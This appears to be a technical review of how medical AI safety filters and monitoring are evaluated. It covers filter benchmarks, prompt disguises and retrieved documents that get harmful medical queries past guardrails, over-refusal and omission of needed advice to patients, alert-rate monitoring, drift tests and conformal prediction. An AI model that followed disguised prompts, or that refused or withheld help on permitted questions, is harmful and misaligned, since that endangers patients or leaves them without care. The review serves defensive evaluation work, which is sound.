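Researchers can test a filter on its own by sending it messages already labelled harmful or harmless and counting how many of each it blocks, which gives its miss rate and false alarm rate. They can also connect the filter to a model and judge the reply the user gets. This reply is a standard refusal if the filter blocks the message, and the model's answer otherwise.

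The two tests can give very different results because the model itself may refuse a dangerous message or answer it safely. In those cases, no harm results whether or not the filter blocks the message.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians confirmed that the filter had missed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but the system as a whole failed in only three of them. In the rest, the chatbot itself apparently responded to the risk. The clinicians mostly reviewed conversations that a language model had selected, so there may have been other misses.

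### A benchmark of dangerous medical questions

In June 2026, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries. It has 110 queries in each of ten categories:

- slow poisoning that looks like natural disease
- covert poisoning and avoiding forensic detection
- deliberate overdose
- lethal drug interactions
- drugs for suicide or euthanasia
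- anaesthesia for illegal organ harvesting
- drug abuse and making others dependent
- chemical and biological weapons
- drugging for sexual assault
- harm to pregnant women or fetuses

About 40% of the queries have a professional or forensic framing, such as a toxicology report, which makes them harder to recognise as dangerous.

Four filters judged these queries and 1,000 harmless questions from American medical licensing exams.

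| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (IBM) | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 46.0% | 0.2% |

None of the four filters had both a high detection rate and a near-zero false alarm rate. OpenAI's filter almost never blocked a harmless question, but it let through more than half of the harmful ones.

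The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its appendix gives ShieldGemma a false alarm rate of 1.3%, not 5.3%, and the reported count of harmful queries that ShieldGemma blocked (1,044 of 1,100) works out to 94.9%. If the 1.3% figure is correct, ShieldGemma would come fairly close to having both advantages.

A filter built for a narrower task may also do better than a general one. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) evaluated a mental-health crisis filter from the company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. The filter caught 99.0% of crises with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, while the general filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA caught fewer than 10% of messages in some crisis categories. But the test messages came from Verily's own dataset, so they may have suited its filter.

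### What the filters add to a model

Li and colleagues then put three of the filters in front of five small open models. A language model scored the replies on four measures. The unsafe response rate is the share of queries that get any unsafe medical content, even if it is vague or hedged. The actionable harm rate counts only replies with unsafe guidance concrete enough to follow. Refusal adequacy measures how well a refusal prevents the harm and how well it is explained. Safe helpfulness measures whether a reply leaves out harmful details and still offers useful guidance, such as where to get care.

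The table shows the unsafe response rates.

| Model | No filter | OpenAI's filter | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Med-V1 (medical) | 11.0% | 9.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 18.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 22.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 61.8% | 34.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's filter blocked 506 queries (46%), but Qwen would have answered only about 24 of those unsafely. The filter lowered Qwen's unsafe response rate from 20.7% to 18.5%. The rate would have fallen to about 11% if the filter's blocks had been unrelated to Qwen's mistakes. The filter seems to have blocked many obviously dangerous queries that Qwen already handled safely, while missing many of the disguised ones that Qwen answered unsafely.

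Mistral and OpenBioLLM refused much less often on their own, so the filter removed 41% and 45% of their unsafe answers, close to its detection rate of 46%. A developer therefore can't tell from a filter's miss rate alone how much it will help, and has to test it with the model it will protect.

The other two filters removed nearly all the unsafe answers from every model, but they also sharply reduced safe helpfulness. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 96.2 out of 100 to 1.3 with either filter, because a bare refusal replaced replies in which the model had declined the dangerous part and offered help. This loss matters most for the queries about overdose and suicide, where the person asking may be in danger. A standard message that included a crisis line or poison centre might recover some of the helpfulness, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

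The model that scored the replies agreed with human reviewers on whether a reply was unsafe in 91% of a sample of 200, so differences such as that between 0.1% and 0.2% are meaningless. The systems with Llama Guard also had refusal scores of almost 100, which is puzzling because the benchmark gives a bare refusal only half marks for adequacy.

The combined tests did not include the larger commercial models. Without a filter, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the queries and GPT-5.5 to 4.1%. A filter in front of GPT-5.3 could prevent very few unsafe answers and would still block some harmless questions.

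Overall rates can hide a weak category, though. Grok 4.3 answered 8.7% of all queries unsafely, but 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons. About 83 of its 96 unsafe answers were in that category.

### Wrongful answers and wrongful refusals

The more harmful requests a model refuses on its own, the fewer a filter has to catch. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tests these refusals with more than 18,000 prompts. The prompts cover eight safety principles: privacy and consent, professional ethics, discrimination, health misinformation, self-harm, illicit medical practice, the limits of medical AI, and public health. Each prompt has one of four harm levels, from harmless to severe.

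The team wrote direct versions of the prompts and three kinds of disguised versions, which used indirect questions, substitutes for sensitive words, or a fictional or academic setting. They disguised both harmful and harmless prompts, which let them measure wrongful compliance (answering a harmful prompt) and wrongful refusal (refusing a harmless one).

Disguising prompts led models to answer harmful ones that they would otherwise have refused, especially when the disguise was an indirect question or role-play. It also led them to treat harmless prompts as harmful more often. The harmless and the most harmful prompts were the hardest to handle correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that these would have been easy to recognise if asked directly, but that rewriting obscured the difference.

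The models' overall scores are harder to interpret. A model earned one point for answering a harmless prompt and none for refusing or hedging. On a severe prompt, it earned a point only for refusing. Hedging earned one point at the mild level and half a point at the moderate level. The best of the 26 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 0.71, and the worst two averaged 0.53.

But the team originally wrote equal numbers of prompts at each level. If the test set kept roughly that balance, a program that refused everything would score 0.75, higher than every model tested. A high score is weak evidence of good judgement, and a hospital would need to see the two error rates separately. The disguised harmless prompts also came from rewriting software, so they may not resemble the unusual messages real patients write.

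The models in this benchmark date from 2023 to 2025, but newer ones also wrongly refuse harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models instructions for a health-care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Across all 72 models, refusing harmless instructions did not correlate significantly with resisting harmful ones, so a model that is better at resisting harmful instructions need not refuse more harmless ones.

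Counting refusals also fails to detect replies that omit something the patient needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared replies to 22 pairs of cases, with a patient asking in one case and a doctor asking about the same problem in the other. In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply of a sedative left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies to the doctor but in none of the five to the patient. Some caution was reasonable because, according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short to reduce the dose to zero safely.

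Across all pairs, replies to patients scored 0.22 points worse for omissions on a 0-to-4 scale (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). The gap may be smaller for ordinary questions, because Gringras kept only cases that had triggered excessive caution in several models.

Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that identified the type of disguise in a prompt and added a reminder to the model instead of blocking the message. Weaker models improved substantially, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 improved only slightly. The team had trained the filter on half of the same dataset, which included all three disguises, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would handle a new one.

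### When added documents change the verdict

In retrieval-augmented generation, a medical AI assistant searches guidelines or patient notes and attaches what it finds to the user's message before the model answers. If the filter also reads the attached documents, they can change how it classifies the message.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with general harmful queries and Wikipedia passages, so their results are not specific to medicine. They gave five filters 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless passages on related subjects. The "flip rate" is the share of cases in which adding the passages changed a filter's verdict.

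Input filters had an average flip rate of 10.9%, and 72% of the flips were for the worse, meaning that the filter passed a query it had previously blocked. Output filters, which judged answers from eight models, had an average flip rate of 8.4%. The team checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

The results behind these averages vary widely. As an input filter, Llama Guard 4 had a flip rate of 24%, and about 90% of the flips were for the worse. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would pass about 216 that it had blocked and block about 24 that it had passed. As an output filter, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guard versions, so testing a filter in one position is a poor guide to how it will perform in the other.

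With harmless queries, the input filters changed their classification about 14% of the time, but two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Harmless documents therefore seem to make filters more likely to classify a message as safe, whether or not it is. This would be consistent with the crisis banner disappearing when researchers added normal blood results, although the cause of that failure is unknown.

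The problem was hard to fix. A single passage caused most of the flips, so shortening the attached text would not help much. Giving one filter more time to reason lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced flips in several filters, but in four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

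A developer could instead have the filter check the user's message before the software attaches any documents. The documents would then need their own check, because they may contain text inserted to mislead the model. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text in retrieved documents could also make models refuse harmless questions. Separate checks would not help a patient who pastes test results into the message itself.

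### Clues that make a test too easy

A filter can get a good score without recognising danger if the harmful test messages differ from the harmless ones in some superficial way. It may have learned only that short messages, or messages with words like "illegally", are usually harmful. Its score will then be too high, and it may miss a harmful message that is long and politely worded.

Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, tested how much wording alone reveals whether a medical prompt is unsafe. They paired each unsafe prompt with a safe one of similar length on the same subject, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple program that looked only at words and short phrases classified 76.9% of the prompts correctly.

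They then built a second set in which neither the safe nor the unsafe prompts could contain certain telltale words. The accuracy of one small language-processing model, which had no special training for the task, fell from 88.4% to 80.1%. With its false alarm rate held at 5%, it caught 78.7% of the unsafe prompts in the first set but only 52.5% in the second. The accuracy of a larger commercial model fell less, from 93.6% to 89.5%. Language models generated most of the prompts, and the two sets may differ in other ways, so excluding those words may not explain the whole drop.

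The same concern applies to MedHarm, which takes only its harmless questions from exams, so a filter might partly separate them from the harmful queries by style. The false alarm rates could be considerably higher for patients who ask innocent questions about overdoses or poisons.

### When dangerous messages are rare

Half of Broyde and Joshi's test prompts were unsafe, as were slightly more than half of the messages in the MedHarm filter test. Unsafe messages are likely to be much rarer in a real clinic.

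Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages are dangerous, and a filter catches 80% of dangerous messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 16 dangerous messages, misses 4, and blocks about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in seven of its blocks is correct. If half of the 10,000 messages were dangerous, the same filter would make 4,000 correct blocks and 50 wrong ones, and nearly 99% of its blocks would be correct.

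The table applies the same calculation to the main MedHarm results, again with 20 dangerous messages in 10,000.

| Filter | Dangerous messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.7 | 739 | 2.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.7 | 529 | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 19.5 | 379 | 4.9% |
| OpenAI's filter | 9.2 | 20 | 32% |

Compared with OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard would flag about 10 more dangerous messages and about 720 more harmless ones. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if the software only adds a crisis line to its normal answer, but if it refuses to answer, about 720 patients get no help with an ordinary question.

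Researchers have measured this effect outside medicine. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), an average of 95.5% of a detector's detections were correct on two datasets where its target was common. On a third dataset, where the target was present in only 10.5% of cases, 18.3% of detections were correct.

The share of dangerous messages varies between services. In a random sample of 600 conversations from the mental-health chatbot, clinicians found six (1.0%) that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At that rate, about 45% of the example filter's blocks would be correct, instead of one in seven.

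The system offered crisis resources in all six dangerous conversations. *Beyond Simulations* calculates from this that it failed in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is reassuring for the service as a whole, but it is not the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous conversations where the system fails. With only six such conversations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. A more precise estimate needs many more dangerous cases. If only 20 messages in 10,000 are dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 dangerous ones.

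## Monitoring inputs and alert rates

Reviewers may have to read tens of thousands of messages to measure a filter's miss rate, and the patients or the software can change again before they finish. Hospitals can automatically check each input as it arrives, compare the distribution of recent inputs with an older one, and count how often each rule fires. These checks don't measure the miss rate, but an unexpected change can show staff where to look.

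### Checks on each input

The simplest checks compare one value with fixed limits or a list. A range check flags a body temperature of 98 °C, and a code check flags a drug code that is not on file. Wrong units can be harder to catch. In the earlier example, a 70 kg patient's weight was entered in pounds, as 154. A range check for adults would accept that entry because some adults weigh 154 kg. Comparing it with the patient's last recorded weight would catch the error, and the ratio of 2.2 would suggest that pounds had been entered as kilograms. This comparison isn't possible for a new patient with no recorded weight.

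*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 image-analysis programs at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get a warning when a category has a new value, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, or when a number falls outside its previous range.

One of these programs outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. It began to fail often after the clinic bought a new type of CT scanner, but staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. An annual review of all the failures showed that they were caused by the large images and thin slices the scanner often produced, rather than by the scanner itself. The team then excluded images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The program had often spent over an hour on such images before failing, whereas a specialist working without it needed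 a median of 44 minutes. Rejecting them saved time, but the team could set these limits only after studying the failures.

### Control charts and changepoints

A rule that fires about 80 times a month will fire more often in some months and less often in others. A control chart helps staff tell this ordinary variation from a change that needs an explanation.

To build one, an analyst takes the average count from a period when the rule was working, here 80. If firings are independent and occur at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the monthly count is the square root of the average, or about 8.9. The analyst draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average, at about 107 and 53, and investigates any month outside them.

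Further tests can pick up smaller changes. One common test looks for eight months in a row on the same side of the average. If nothing has changed, the chance of this in any given eight months is about 1 in 128. Adding tests or narrowing the limits finds changes sooner but also produces more false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends designing charts to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as quickly as possible.

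Changepoint detection estimates when an average changed. Suppose a rule fires 40 times a day in one week and 30 times a day in the next. The program calculates how probable these counts are if the rate was 35 for all 14 days, and how probable they are if the rate changed from 40 to 30 after the seventh day. If the firings are random, the counts are about 150 times as probable with the change as without it. The program repeats the comparison for every possible day of change and keeps the largest ratio. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the program reports a change only when this ratio exceeds a threshold.

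Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, adapted this idea to daily alert counts, which usually drop at weekends. Their method estimates the weekly pattern from 140 days of data, removes it, and searches the latest 14 days for a change, giving less weight to single odd days. On 14 rules with 22 known changes, it detected changes faster than older methods at almost every false alarm rate. In simulations with changes of different sizes, it was not significantly better than the other methods when the alert rate rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, and all of them came closer to random guessing.

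### Alert monitoring in Oregon and Boston

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of alerts at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon. The data covered 226 rules and 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule active for one month). One researcher looked at a graph for every rule and picked out 21 rules with unusual patterns. The team confirmed malfunctions in four of these, found other explanations for eight, and could not classify the remaining nine.

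Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions:

- An alert about enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, depended on a dummy drug entry that led doctors to the correct order form. Pharmacy staff added the real drug to the menu, and doctors chose that instead. Alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10.
- A reminder to record the height of blood-cancer patients, which staff need for calculating chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital retired the clinic's entry in the record system.
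- A flu vaccination alert stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times.
- An alert about drugs for coronary artery disease at least doubled after an edit that should have reduced it, and nobody could explain why.

The explanation for the enoxaparin alert is incomplete, because the paper dates the drop to May 2015 but the menu change to July.

The team could use control charts on only 154 of the rules, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. The charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that the researcher had picked out by eye. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95%, but it measures agreement with one person's judgement, not the share of malfunctions found. The team did not investigate the other 44 flagged rules, which were about a third of the 135 that had looked normal to the researcher.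 If most of those 44 were working properly, the charts would have produced many false alarms.

Investigating a signal was also slow. The team searched edit histories and work logs and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinicians. The record system had overwritten old versions of the rules, and some of the changes were several years old. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year. The number could be higher if some of the nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions.

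*Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six statistical models on four Boston alerts known to have malfunctioned. Five of the models found the anomalies in the lead-test reminder and in a reminder about pneumococcal vaccination. The sixth, which compares medians, found the anomaly in the amiodarone reminder. That reminder had fired less and less often instead of stopping at once, which may be why it needed a different method. A hospital may therefore need more than one model, but a test on four faulty alerts can't show how many false signals the models would produce on hundreds of working ones.

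Partners HealthCare, now called Mass General Brigham, began monitoring its alerts routinely in 2015. Each new or revised rule first runs silently for at least two weeks, and staff read a random sample of the records on which it fired. If 60 sampled firings in a row are correct, staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rule's firings are wrong. After switching the rule on, they monitor it for at least another two weeks.

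In the first two years, 248 rules went through this process. All had passed formal testing, but the silent run revealed a malfunction or significant room for improvement in 92 (37%). Another check after activation found problems with 45 (18%), nearly all caused by moving the rule from the test system to the live one. A reminder to record a patient's main problem fired for more than 1,000 patients a day in its silent run, and for fewer than 100 a day after two rounds of repairs.

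A program also checks every active rule weekly (about 570 rules in June 2017). It forecasts each rule's daily count from past counts, weighting recent days against older ones in whatever way gives the best forecasts. If the best weighting relies heavily on recent days, the rate has probably changed. Staff tested the program on 380 graphs they had classified by eye, and reported a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96.2%. These figures imply that only eight of the graphs contained a real change and that the program found six of them, so the sensitivity is very uncertain.

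Between November 2016 and September 2017 the program flagged 128 changes, or nearly three a week. Staff reviewed 97 of them and had to revise the rule in five cases. In 63 others the change was real but needed no action, 24 were false signals, and five were still under investigation. In one useful case, the program flagged a change in an alert that relied on an outside company's software for advice on ordering scans. The company's service had failed, and doctors stopped getting the alert, with no error message. The program also flagged the same alert on the Fourth of July, when doctors ordered fewer scans.

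This took specialised staff and a data system that the organisation built itself. A smaller hospital may not have either.

### Unusual counts and faulty rules

Most unusual alert counts in Boston had a cause other than a faulty rule, and counts can also shift when the hospital changes but the rule does not. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, fired much more often in April, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. A panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert, and a technical group found no error in its logic and no change to the software.

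Al Wahsh and colleagues still call this a malfunction because they use the word for any undesired output. Kassakian and colleagues use it only for a rule that does not work as designed. The narrower definition is more useful for finding broken rules, since the isolation alert may have been working as written. But its designers had apparently not planned for the change in masking policy, so the rule could still need revision. The same could be true of the sepsis alerts that increased during COVID-19.

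A rule can also be faulty when its alert count looks normal. At Partners, an alert warned nurses who were about to give a dose too soon after the previous one, but it did not appear for student nurses. Someone eventually reported this, and the repair raised the count only slightly. In another case, staff repaired a reminder about preventing blood clots, but the count stayed the same because a defect in the record software kept the repair from working. The count dropped only after an upgrade. An unchanged count can therefore be a warning sign when staff expect a repair to change it.

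### How long a silence must last

The time it takes to notice that a rule has stopped completely depends on how often it normally fires. Suppose a working rule fires at random, at a steady average rate of λ times per week. The chance that it doesn't fire in t weeks is e^(−λt). This chance falls below 1% when λt exceeds ln(100), or about 4.6, so staff must wait long enough that a working rule would be expected to fire about 4.6 times.

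| Normal rate | Chance that a silent week is innocent | Silence needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 a day | practically zero | about 3 hours |
| 2 a week | 13.5% | 2.3 weeks |
| 1 a month | 79% | 4.6 months |
| 1 a year | 98% | 4.6 years |

The three-hour figure assumes that the rule fires as often at night as during the day. Even if it doesn't, a full day without alerts would be decisive, because the chance of that happening at the usual alert rate is about 4 in a billion billion.

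At the Mayo Clinic, a program that maps nerve pathways in the brain normally ran about 29 times a week. Its weekly count dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so they no longer reached the program. For a program that normally runs so often, chance could not plausibly explain even one week without a run. Another of the clinic's programs averages only three runs a week. If those runs are random, it will have about two or three weeks a year without a run even when nothing is wrong.

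A 1% cut-off can also be too loose for a large hospital. If staff applied it to 570 working rules, they could expect between five and six false signals at each weekly check. A stricter cut-off would reduce these, but staff would have to wait longer before they could conclude that a rule that rarely fires had stopped working.

Partial failures take longer to detect. If the rule that fires 40 times a day stops working for a tenth of its patients, the expected count falls to 36, a drop smaller than the ordinary daily variation of about 6. The total shortfall reaches three standard deviations only after 23 days, even if the normal rate is known exactly and weekends are no different from weekdays.

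Rules against rare disasters are the hardest to monitor. A hard stop for a fatal chemotherapy overdose might fire once a year, so it could be broken for several years before the lack of alerts looked suspicious. Staff can test such a rule by entering fictitious dangerous orders, as in the Leapfrog test, and find out the same day whether it works.

### Drift tests on input data

Counting firings gives little information about a model that scores every patient, because the model keeps producing scores even when its inputs have changed. Hospitals can instead use a two-sample test to compare recent inputs with older ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes several such tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numbers and the chi-squared test for categories such as sex or hospital unit.

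A hospital could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare 1,000 old results with 1,000 recent ones for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme in the blood. For each value, the test calculates the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 80% of the old results but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 250 units, and the difference is smaller everywhere else, the statistic is 0.10. With no real change, two samples of this size would differ by more than about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the test signals a shift. With 100 results in each sample, the limit would be about 0.19, and a difference of 0.10 would not signal a shift.

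According to the review, tests of this kind allow decisions without a threshold, but someone still has to choose how low a probability must be to count as a signal. A signal also doesn't show that patients are at risk, because with enough data a test will detect differences too small to affect any decision.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose which chronically ill patients should get regular follow-up from nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in patients' latest LDH values in mid-2023. Clalit then ran the model on past data up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The paper concludes that a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the final scores, which implies that this one had little effect.

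Monitoring a model with many inputs takes more data, because a test on all the inputs together can lose power. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends choosing cases carefully so that staff have fewer outcomes to check. It also proposes separate tests for changed inputs and changed performance, and cites the FDA's expectations of statistical validity as one reason to use formal tests.

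### Harmful shifts in Toronto hospitals

Researchers studied drift in the records of 109,802 patients on the general medical wards of seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. They trained a model to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die within the next two weeks. They then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the model's outputs instead of testing each of its 91 inputs separately. This test can be run without knowing who later died, which is useful because deaths are rare enough that a fall in accuracy might take months to show up.

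The team trained models on one group of patients and tested them on another. Accuracy fell, and the test detected a shift, when models moved:

- from community hospitals to academic ones
- from daytime to night-time admissions
- from patients admitted from elsewhere to those admitted from nursing homes
- between patients who came from acute-care institutions and those who did not, in either direction

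Several of these problems appeared only when models were transferred in one direction. Models trained at academic hospitals, for example, transferred well to community hospitals. A hospital buying a model therefore needs to know where the model was trained, as well as how accurate it was there.

The researchers defined a shift as harmful if the statistical difference was significant. The test found no harmful shift between seasons or sexes, but it did flag one for patients aged 45 to 64, even though the model's AUROC did not fall for them.

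They then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that included the start of COVID-19. Each day they tested 1,000 patients from the previous 14 days for drift. Retraining the model whenever the test detected drift gave better results than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. A test threshold of 0.01 worked best. Using more past data for retraining helped up to about 180 days, but performance declined beyond that. Too many rounds of training on new data also made the model worse over time. Training on data from all seven hospitals together was never the best choice for any of them.

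These results come from past records, and the researchers warn that the best settings will differ for other tasks and hospitals. A model in live use would also affect its own future training data. If its warnings led doctors to save patients, those patients would enter the records as survivors, and a retrained model could learn that their symptoms were less dangerous than they are.

### A single hostile input

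A drift test is poorly suited to detecting an attack because it compares groups of records. In a sample of 1,000, changing one record can alter any of the shares in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by at most 0.001, far less than the 0.06 difference needed for a signal. Even 50 hostile records could alter a share by at most 0.05, which would not be enough on its own. An attack may also leave the monitored data unchanged. Text inserted into an imported clinical note, for example, does not alter the patient's age or laboratory results.

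Alert counts can also miss a single hostile input. If one disguised message gets past a filter that normally blocks 40 a day, the count may be 39, which is within the normal range. An attacker who sends thousands of variants may cause a visible rise in blocked messages, but staff may not investigate until after one has got through. To stop a hostile input before it does harm, the system has to assess that input individually, by checking its contents or by checking for signs that its own answer is unreliable.

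## Flagging uncertain cases for a human

An uncertainty flag marks a single answer as possibly unreliable. The software scores each case, compares the score with a threshold, and passes doubtful cases to a clinician, which is called escalation. Nobody has to list the dangerous inputs in advance, but the flag works only if wrong answers tend to be scored as more uncertain than right ones.

### What the score measures

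Researchers judge an uncertainty score by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, is how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the accuracy. If a score is perfectly calibrated, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to check. Another model might report 99% for all its right answers and 97% for all its wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, but flagging every answer below 98% would catch all its errors. Flagging therefore depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters more if clinicians see the percentage.

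The easiest score to get is the model's own probability. A program that reads X-rays gives each possible finding a probability, and the software can flag an image if the highest probability is low. With a language model, the software can average the probabilities of the words in the answer or prompt the model to rate its certainty.

The software can also run the same question through the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give option i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 bits for ten identical answers, about 0.47 for a nine-to-one split, and 1 for an even split between two options. Comparing answers from different models works similarly and may reveal a mistake that one model makes every time.

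To calculate a distance score, the software turns each input into a list of numbers that represents its main features, then measures how far this list is from those of the training cases. Because the score doesn't depend on the model's answer, it can flag a strange input even when the model gives its answer a high probability. The chest X-ray system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* combines a distance score with three scores based on the model's output, partly to catch limb X-rays uploaded by mistake.

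*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several of these scores on 1,810 exam-style questions from 11 clinical specialties, using ten open language models. Disagreement among ten repeated answers worked best overall, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best discrimination, even though it answered only about half the obstetrics questions correctly and had some of the worst calibration. Scores from a weak model can therefore flag its errors fairly well, sometimes better than scores from a more accurate model.

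Testoni and Calixto tested a method that needs less computation than asking a model for repeated answers, and it performed almost as well on the two models they tried. It used the length of the model's written reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it, and how often the word "Wait" appeared.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a score into a rule with a chosen error rate. The software produces a set of answers that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains exactly one answer, the software can proceed; otherwise, it sends the case to a human.

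For a program that chooses among diagnoses, the procedure is as follows:

1. Staff collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that were not part of the model's training data. These are the calibration cases.
2. The software scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error target α, the cut-off has rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
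4. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the software keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20% and a blood clot 10%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure, and a clinician has to decide between them.

The correct diagnosis is in the set whenever its score is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores, counting the new patient's. If the new patient resembles the calibration patients and there are no ties, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that the set contains the correct diagnosis, called its coverage, is therefore 90%.

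Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, state the general guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α, however good or bad the model is. A bad model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires "exchangeability", which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The guarantee holds on average over both patients and possible calibration sets. With a single calibration set of 99 cases, long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. No method can guarantee the target for every kind of patient without further assumptions (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021).

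When a hospital uses the sets to decide which cases need review, the error rate among single-answer sets can also exceed 10%, because a 90% coverage rate is an average over all patients. If 60% of patients get a single answer and all the errors are among them, one in six of the unreviewed answers is wrong.

Testoni and Calixto applied a version of conformal prediction to three large language models, aiming for sets of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. The sets did so 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 90.1% for the medical model OpenBioLLM and 85.5% for Llama 3.1. OpenBioLLM's rate was 92.4% on cardiology questions but 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama's sets contained an average of 1.08 answers, so most questions would not have been flagged for review, although about one set in seven lacked the right answer.

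### Coverage after the patients change

Suppose coverage is 93.3% for patients in group A and 60% for patients in group B. When 90% of patients belong to group A, average coverage is 90%, which meets the target. If the two groups become equally common, the average falls to 76.7%. The number of sets without the right diagnosis rises from 100 to 233 per 1,000 patients, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

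A hospital that records each patient's group can calibrate the groups separately, if it has enough cases of each. Tibshirani and colleagues propose a more general method that weights each calibration case by how common such cases are among the new patients, divided by how common they were before. In the example, cases from group A get a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and those from group B get 50/10, or 5. The new cut-off is the smallest score at which the cases at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's own weight.

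This restores the average coverage but makes it less stable, because it now depends heavily on a few cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 89 cases from group A and 10 from group B, the effective number is only about 36, rather than 99.

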